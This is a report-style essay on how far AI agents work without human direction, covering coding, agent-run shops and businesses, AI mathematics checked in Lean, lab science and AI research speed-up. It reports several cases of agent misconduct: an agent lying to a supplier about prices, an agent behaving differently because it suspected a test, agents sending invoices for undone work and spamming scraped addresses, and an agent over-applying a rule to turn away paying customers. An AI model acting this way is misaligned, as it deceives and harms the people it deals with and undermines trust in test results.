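The computing was cheap. In April 2026 the company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If the 1.46-fold estimate is right, AI added about 14 pull requests per developer that month, at a computing cost of about $60 each, excluding review.

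The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but the number of reversals per developer rose about 1.4-fold because there were so many more changes. Reversal counts also leave out faults that take a long time to cause trouble.

Human reviewers couldn't keep up with the company's pull requests, which tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. These figures imply that the number of pull requests no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from 39% to 21%.

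Agents gained autonomy partly because people ran out of time to check them, which is close to what Catalini and colleagues predicted. The reversal rate stayed flat, which may mean that much of the lost review caught few problems, or that the damage has not shown up yet.

The pattern is less clear in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests in open-source AI projects, and that the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor, so the gap may reflect who uses agents more than how reviewers treat the code.

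### More code, but not many more products

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to follow the effects of AI from writing code to releasing software. It compared people who had just started using an AI tool with similar developers from a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which edit code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which take a task and return a pull request.

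| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

Adding up each row gives the effect of using all three tools, which is an increase of about 180% in commits and 30% in releases. The 30% leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves, so it is fairer to compare it with the increase in commits from the other two tools, about 140%.

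That is still a large gap, and bottlenecks elsewhere in the work could explain it. Suppose a new app for the shop takes ten weeks. Writing the code takes four, and the other six go to deciding what the app should do, agreeing with the warehouse on how it will handle returns, reviewing the code and trying the app on customers. If the developer writes code 2.4 times as fast, the four weeks shrink to 1.7 and the app takes 7.7, so the developer can release 30% more apps a year. Agents may be able to take over some of the non-coding work, and the researchers expect the gap to narrow as they do.

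Customers also have to want the software. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet total use of each month's new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or, for Apple, ratings, didn't rise on Apple's, Google's or Chrome's store. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The number with at least ten ratings has probably still risen, since 14% of 100,000 is more than 21% of 50,000. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or whether good ones are struggling to get noticed.

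App store figures leave out software that companies write for their own use, such as a program for a shop's warehouse. Release counts also don't measure how much existing products improve. The Bun rewrite took 6,778 commits and led to one new version, so it would look like a huge amount of coding with almost no output, even though it fixed 128 bugs in a tool with 22 million downloads a month.

### How much of the gain comes from autonomy?

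Interactive agents raised commits three times as much as autocomplete did. This suggests that an AI that edits files and runs tests is much more useful to programmers than one that only proposes code. Some of the difference must come from better models, though, since the autocomplete figures are from 2022.

Letting agents work alone increased commits less than supervised use did. It increased pull requests slightly more, but someone still had to review them. Most of the measured gain in coding therefore came from supervised work, as critics of the claim that agents are useful would expect.

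The rewrites show where closer supervision becomes impractical. Sumner's agents wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, and a person checking 500 lines an hour would need over two and a half hours to review one minute of peak output. Approving every edit would have made the 11-day schedule impossible, so the project depended on letting agents act alone within limits. But Sumner made the large decisions, which were to translate everything at once and to keep the new code as close as possible to the old. The agents' success is therefore better evidence for the value of letting them act without approval than for the value of their long-range planning.

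Tests also let an agent learn by trial and error what it can't predict, and a developer can usually undo a bad change quickly. Much other work lacks one or both of these advantages. The shop's two-year carrier contract, for example, lacks both.

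## Can agents run a business?

Unlike a coding agent, an agent that sets prices or hires people may not learn for weeks whether it chose well, and meanwhile it has to deal with customers and suppliers who want something from it. Researchers have tested how agents handle this by giving them small businesses to run, the first of which sold goods from a fridge.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the results. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices, decided when to restock and answered customers on a messaging service. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves and, without telling the agent, acted as the wholesaler. An ordinary self-checkout program charged the prices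 Claudius set.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but it lost money. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online.

Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. An employee questioned giving staff a 25% discount when 99% of the shop's customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

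Most of these mistakes had little to do with long-range planning. Claudius lacked cost information it could have looked up, gave in to pressure, and didn't reliably remember its own decisions. The soft drink mistake came closest to a planning failure, because a few minutes' work would have earned about $85.

### Procedures, records and an AI boss

For the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the developers switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. They added a customer database and changed the stock records to always show what Claudius had paid for each item. They also told it to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and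 London.

Anthropic thinks forcing Claudius to follow procedures was one of the most useful changes. But it made many changes over the same months, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

A second agent, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, as Catalini and colleagues would expect when one AI checks another.

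People could still fool the agents. An employee proposed a deal to lock in the price of onions for January, and both agents were ready to sign until someone else mentioned a 1958 US law that bans onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded the agent running the machine in their newsroom to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

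Claudius had no access to a payment system, so it had to go through a person to buy anything. In the improved business, a person therefore supervised its spending, but it set prices on its own. It might have done better with a little less autonomy over prices too. The chief executive's rule against margins below 50% was only an instruction in a message. A few lines of ordinary code could have stopped the checkout from accepting any price below cost.

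### Why a simulated market is easier

Andon Labs also tests agents in a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*, which gives an agent $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as possible from a vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Suppliers may overcharge it or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, so the agent has to stay organized for a long time.

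GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench in September 2026 with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for the smaller GPT-6 Sol, which cost $104 per run in computing, compared with $810 for Astra. Grok 4.3, a model from earlier in 2026, finished with $35.

These are impressive results for a business that starts with $500, but the simulation leaves out some expensive parts of running one. The agent moves stock into the machine with a command. Paying a person $25 an hour to do this for an hour a day would cost $9,125 a year, more than half of Astra's balance. The simulation also supplies the customers, so the agent never has to persuade anyone to visit. How much they buy depends on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week.

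Dishonesty also carries less risk in a simulation. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 for a soda but told another that it was paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched the invented price. A real supplier might find out and refuse to deal with the company again. Lying wasn't necessary for a high score, however, since Andon Labs says that GPT-6 Astra never lied.

Sometimes an agent does worse because it recognizes that it is being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November. It recalled the paper about the benchmark and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and unhappy customers were traps. It placed small orders and so missed the wholesale discounts. Its score may reflect that suspicion more than how it would run a real vending machine.

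### Rent, staff and too few customers

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, with an agent called Luna in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* gives its budget as $100,000. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, and Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours, decor and staff, according to blooloop. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the staff greeting customers and restocking the shelves. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs has put protections in place for them.

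In August, for the first time, a worker was fired on Luna's recommendation. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

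Luna had predicted a profit within three months. In September, about five months after the shop opened, Slashdot quoted a reporter who had visited and found that it had no customers and was losing money fast.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has had similar trouble. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and started with $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged the electricity, got a permit for outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a few employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered the bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

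An Andon Labs employee blamed the limited amount of text the model can consider at once. When an old order drops out of that text, Mona can no longer take it into account. An ordinary stock-control program, which does no planning, would probably have prevented the glove order.

Better records wouldn't bring in customers, though. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that in November customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days Mona's computing cost at least as much as the café took in. Many cafés with human managers fail too, so without a person running a similar café on the same budget for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the loss Mona caused.

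### Starting from nothing

An agent that starts its own business has to find customers as well as serve them. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tested whether agents could do this with 15 online businesses, five for each of three models, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents thought of the businesses themselves. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and web hosting, and ran for just over three days from 30 November. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours.

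| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising and applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Fable 5.2 made nearly all the sales, selling funeral programmes, reports for building permits and other small services for $698 in total. This suggests that the vending simulation poorly predicts which agents can sell in a real market.

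Fable's five businesses took in about $698 and lost $1,013 in total, so they must have spent about $1,711. Only 1.7% of people who clicked on their advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, and the businesses would have lost only about $14 each, before any extra cost of filling the orders. None of these figures includes computing costs. The businesses had run for only three days, and few human founders would make a profit that soon.

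In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs, which runs similar experiments, gave an agent a head start by having it take over a working phone app with 61 users. The agent made some useful changes to the code but spent most of its 24 hours looking for a way to reach customers. It gained five users and made no revenue.

Agents can also do a lot of damage when they get stuck. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible in three days. None made any. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers from an online forum and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices, but an owner who cared only about profit would have had less reason to.

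### Handing over one department

Established companies already have products, customers and records, so an agent there can take over part of the work. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere released in December 2024, tests agents on 175 tasks at an invented software company, where they use internal websites and message simulated colleagues. The best agent at launch, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24% of the tasks. In a 2025 update, the best agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed about 30%. Both models are now very old, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. In one failure that is still instructive, an agent couldn't find the colleague it needed to ask, so it gave another user that colleague's name.

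The best-known case in customer service is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In February 2024 Klarna said its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time employees. The assistant answered routine questions and handled requests such as refunds, while people took the rest. In May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

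But Klarna didn't withdraw the assistant. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time employees. Its change of course is therefore evidence that it had removed too many people, but not that it regretted using AI for most chats. All of these figures come from Klarna, which was promoting itself as a leader in AI. They also don't show whether the poor answers came from missing information, poor judgement or a lack of authority to fix the customer's problem.

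Walmart has used a chatbot to negotiate with suppliers that its buyers had no time for. A 2022 article in *Harvard Business Review*, written partly by Walmart managers, describes a trial in Canada with 89 suppliers of goods such as shopping carts. The chatbot reached a deal with 64% of them and saved 1.5% on average. People chose the suppliers and decided which concessions Walmart could offer, and the chatbot followed a structured script to settle terms within those limits. This is much less ambitious than running a café, but even a small saving was worthwhile because Walmart would otherwise not have negotiated with many of these suppliers.

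### Which decisions have agents taken over?

| Business | What the agent decided | What people did | Limits set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, second phase | Products, prices, replies to customers | Checked purchases, stocked shelves, stopped illegal deals | No access to payments |
| Andon Market | Products, prices, hours, choice of staff | Signed the lease, served customers, reviewed a dismissal | $100,000 budget |
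| Stockholm café | Hiring, suppliers, orders | Made and served the food | $21,000 budget |
| The 15 online businesses | Business idea, product, advertising | Wrote the rules | $1,000 each, no unsolicited messages |
| Klarna | Answers to routine questions | Handled the other cases | Customers can ask for a person |
| Walmart's trial | Terms of each deal | Chose suppliers and possible concessions | Script and range of terms |

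Agents have taken over pricing, ordering, recruitment, routine customer service and small negotiations in some places. None of these agents has run a sizeable company at a profit without people. Project Vend came closest to a profitable agent-run business, but it consisted of a few office fridges, and people checked the purchases.

The companies that seem to have gained most from AI gave it a narrow set of decisions inside a business that already worked. This supports critics who say supervised workflows can provide much of the value. But the online shop's manager would still have a reason to buy an agent, because it could take over pricing and complaints without running the whole shop.

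The failures also leave the value of planning largely untested. A better planner might have found more customers for the café, or realized that nobody wanted what Andon Market was selling. Better records and a few fixed rules could have prevented many of the other losses, which came from forgotten orders, unchecked prices and discounts given to customers who asked.

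## Can agents do science without human direction?

Agents have been far more successful at mathematics than at running cafés. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. He found the proof with Claude and guided much of the work, but other AI results from the same autumn involved far less human direction.

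### From guided proofs to single prompts

The Riemann hypothesis limits how much the count of primes up to a given number can differ from the standard estimate, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is only about 38,000 too high. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the given number.

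*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account of working with Claude. Alpöge says he started from two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the matching situation in the full problem. He writes that Claude then came up with one surprising step after another and "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline covers about six weeks and begins with a related result from OpenAI.

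It's hard to say how much the guidance mattered. Anthropic had already asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis that summer. Claude failed, but found a different new result along the way and recommended that a human number theorist check it. By November Claude had Alpöge's idea to work with, but it may also have been a better model.

People were less involved in Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding yes-or-no answers to *n* questions that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three questions. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra question doubles the work. Under the hypothesis, even the best method's worst-case work must grow by some fixed factor greater than 1 for each extra question. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose work eventually grows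 more slowly than this, however close to 1 the factor is.

An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", although someone presumably set the problem. It produced 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which would cost $700 at an assumed price of $50 per million, not counting any failed attempts. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The site hosting the paper labels it as mostly AI-written, with "some parts" understood by people.

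OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts reporting solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9% of the total. Within a day it withdrew three manuscripts that had a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

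A model that gets no guidance can still depend on human ideas. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that hours earlier the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress he had made with Alpöge, which built on a research programme started by two other mathematicians. The announcement led to an argument about credit. Who deserves the credit may not matter to a buyer, but whether agents would make as much progress in a field where people had not already found a promising approach does.

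### How Lean checks a proof

Most of these results came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A program called the kernel checks that every step of a Lean proof follows from the basic axioms or from something already proved, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the proof.

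A person still has to check that the theorem in the code is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers if *n* is 3 or more. A careless version in Lean that allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean could never accept a proof of that version. But if the mistake had made the theorem easier to prove, Lean might have accepted a correct proof of the wrong statement.

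This check was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement takes only a few lines and experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Nobody had to read the proof's 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's version of the statement. Several independent checkers had also accepted the proof, which guards against a fault in any one of them. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proven unable to accept a false proof.

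*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one program took about 28 minutes to check the proof on a large computer and another took just over three minutes. If renting the computer costs $5 an hour, the slower check costs about $2.30. The proof would fill more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). At an optimistic ten pages an hour, one person would need over 12 years of full-time work to read it.

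Until recently, the most laborious part of checking a proof by computer was translating it into code. Hales (2026) says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how tightly spheres can be packed, took around 20 years of human work and came to 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Taylor (2026) offers instructions in *Lean for the working mathematician* that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers.

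Such an easy and thorough check makes an unreliable agent useful. An agent that succeeds at 9% of its jobs would ruin a café, but a mathematician can discard its failures with little effort. OpenAI made only partial use of this check. About 45% of its papers came with Lean code, and none of the three papers it withdrew had any. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem.

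Checking also takes more work when the statement is complicated. The AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof took many mathematicians decades. The definitions needed to state it take around 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. A Lean check also doesn't explain a proof or show whether the theorem was worth proving. Alpöge expects others to simplify the Riemann proof considerably, and the Lean communities are looking forward to mathematicians explaining its ideas.

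### Two laboratories

Laboratory science has no equivalent of Lean. An agent has to wait for an experiment, and the result may be ambiguous.

FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory, introduced an AI system called Robin in 2025. People chose the goal of treating dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature, proposed helping certain cells in the eye to clear away waste, and suggested drugs and a way to test them. People ran the experiments on cells in a dish. Robin analysed the results and chose more drugs to try, including ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. The experiments confirmed that ripasudil makes the cells clear more waste. Trials in patients are needed to show whether it saves anyone's sight.

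OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a second project in February 2026, in which robots did most of the physical work. The companies chose the goal of lowering the cost of making proteins without living cells. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed batches of chemical mixtures, Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. Staff prepared the chemicals and helped improve the procedures. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making a test protein was 40% below the previous best. The result applies to one protein, so the best mixture for another might be different.

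| Work | Who chose the question | Who planned the work | What confirmed the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge, then mostly Claude | Lean |
| 3-SAT algorithm | Not stated | Claude | Lean |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | OpenAI | An unreleased model | Lean, for some of them |
| Robin | FutureHouse | Robin | Experiments on cells, run by people |
| Cheaper proteins | OpenAI and Ginkgo | GPT-5 | Experiments run by robots |

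Over six rounds, GPT-5 had only five chances to change its plan in response to results. In the same time, an agent working on a proof can have Lean check thousands of attempts. Each decision therefore matters more in the laboratory, which fits Carlsmith's claim that planning is most useful when there are few attempts. But better planning doesn't make an experiment run faster. If designing a round took people one week and running it took three weeks, an AI that designed it instantly would cut the total time by only a quarter.

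An automated laboratory can also misinterpret its results. A-Lab, which uses robots to make new materials, produced dozens of compounds, but *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that later scrutiny raised doubts about how it had identified them.

### The record of "AI scientists"

Ding and colleagues looked at how easily an outsider could check the claims of research agents, mainly in computing and AI. Of 24 working systems, 20 had released their code, but only nine had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Only nine reported any method for checking that a finding was new.

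Nine systems ran in a closed loop, using the results of each step in the next. The survey classes seven of these loops as mechanical re-runs. For the eighth, the only evidence that it worked came from its developers. The ninth had outside confirmation, but it was an older materials-science system that didn't use a language model. These ratings involve judgement, and the survey's second coder agreed with the first less often about autonomy and novelty than about what the developers had released.

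A finding can be true even if the logs are missing, but without them it is hard to tell whether the agent tried many analyses and reported the best one. Suppose an agent tests 20 useless drugs, and each has a 5% chance of looking effective by luck. The chance that at least one looks effective is 64%. A paper about that drug could have working code and correct arithmetic, and its conclusion could still be wrong. Someone who sees only the final paper would probably miss the problem, but could spot it in minutes with the full log.

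### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and laboratory science. Experiments take computing time, but a benchmark can score a new model quickly and without human judgement. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing.

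METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index of benchmarks, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

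METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If progress really is twice as fast as before, AI would be adding about 80% to the old pace. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast and AI's share is the same, AI would be adding about 24%.

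Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR saw that evidence and was free to publish its main conclusions, but it says that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Anthropic seems to have been unsure how large the speed-up was. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", whereas the private version said that it might plausibly be more.

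Even a reliable figure of two wouldn't measure how much of the work agents do on their own, because people could be choosing every experiment and using agents only to write the code. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a forecast, extrapolated from Anthropic's data, that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, which implies that people mostly lead it now. The estimate also covers well-specified tasks. In their own tests, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, so choosing what to measure may be one of the last parts of AI research that people hand over.

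### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Scientists in other fields also think AI saves them time. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. These are the scientists' own estimates, and the programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged how AI affected their speed.

About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. This is what one would expect if AI speeds up generating hypotheses more than testing them. Suppose a laboratory used to come up with four hypotheses a month and test all four. With AI, it comes up with eight and tests five. It tests 25% more hypotheses than before, but its backlog grows by three a month.

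A longer list is useful if it lets the laboratory choose better experiments. If an agent can pick out the five most promising of the eight, the laboratory may learn well over 25% more. If it can't, the laboratory loses little by leaving three untested, but someone has spent time reading all eight. So an agent's value to this laboratory depends mostly on how well it predicts the results of experiments. Robin's choice of ripasudil is encouraging, but the survey can't show how often such choices work.

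Mathematics makes the best case so far that long-range planning by AI is valuable. Lean can check that a step is valid, but not which of the countless valid steps leads towards the theorem, and nobody could prove the Riemann hypothesis by trying them all. Unlike the agents that rewrote Bun, Claude had no existing program to copy. But it could fail any number of times, because each failed attempt used only computing time. A drug company that lets an agent choose its experiments loses months of laboratory time with each wrong choice.

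## What are buyers paying for, and how much do they delegate?

What customers buy is a clue to what agents are worth to them, because customers know things about their own work that no benchmark measures. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in a November 2026 securities filing, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. Fortune (2026) put its second-quarter revenue at more than $11.5 billion, so revenue rose by almost half in one quarter. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts annualized revenue (a recent period scaled up to a full year) at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as those two.

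### What revenue can and can't show

Only part of that money pays for agents. Sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed an annual rate of $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, puts the company's total rate that month at $14 billion, so Claude Code brought in about 18% of it. The share from all agents was higher, because many companies build their own agents and pay Anthropic to run the model behind them. By late May the total rate had reached $47 billion, and Patience attributes the growth mainly to Claude Code and business customers.

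Revenue shows that customers expect to gain from AI, but not whether they do. If the online shop pays $1,200 a month for an agent, the developer earns the same revenue whether the agent saves the shop $3,000 or nothing. Repeat purchases are better evidence that customers gain. Sacra reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%. This measure compares what the same customers spend at two dates, usually a year apart, so existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before. Few firms would do that if their first year with Claude had been a clear failure. But a firm may also spend more because its competitors do, or because its programmers are writing more code, which doesn't always lead to more finished software.

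Customers are probably not buying only because Anthropic's price is too low to last. Its operating loss for the quarter was $567 million, about 3% of revenue, and a price rise of 3% or 4% would have covered it if customers had bought the same amount. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the quarter. Stewart reports that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, so the work customers buy today should get cheaper to supply.

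Price already limits what people use the best models for. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks aren't worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2. A cheaper model would probably be good enough to write a shop's product descriptions, for example.

### OpenAI's use of its own agents

OpenAI's researchers use agents far more heavily than ordinary customers do. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 of coding-agent computing a day, valued at the prices OpenAI charges other companies. By October, the median was $2,400 and the 90th percentile was $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds the growth rate stated in its title. At $2,400 a day, a researcher would use about $550,000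 of computing over 230 working days.

But OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, and the researchers pay nothing, so these totals are a better measure of how much they use agents than of what the agents are worth. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. For a team of ten, that means preferring six people with agents to ten without. If they expect the six to get at least as much done, each must do about two-thirds more. The question was hypothetical, however, and respondents may be less willing to give up colleagues in practice.

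### Whole tasks and shared tasks

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations by how the user and Claude divide the work. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a complete task, such as translating a document, and adds little. In a "feedback loop", the user hands over a task and then asks for changes. Both types count as automation, while conversations in which the user and Claude work on something together count as augmentation.

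*Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% of the total in eight months. In February 2026, though, Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation had increased slightly, both in the Claude app and in the API, which lets other companies' software call the model. This may be partly because programmers are moving from the app to Claude Code, a shift that The Decoder describes. Their move would leave the app with a larger proportion of tasks that people like to work on with Claude, and it could also raise augmentation in the API if programmers guide Claude more than automated business software does.

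The automated share can also fall while buyers are handing over more work. Suppose the shop uses AI for ten jobs a month and hands over eight of them completely. A better agent comes out, so the shop hands over all ten and starts working with the agent on ten harder jobs that the shop had never tried. The automated share drops from 80% to 50%, even though the shop now hands over ten jobs instead of eight.

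The June 2026 index adds a more direct measure of autonomy. For each conversation, Anthropic (2026) has a model rate how much Claude decided for itself, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had a single human prompt.

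Better models explain only some of this, because a gap of 0.26 points remained among conversations that used Claude Sonnet. The product itself may encourage people to delegate, or people who like delegating may choose Claude Code.

### How closely people watch

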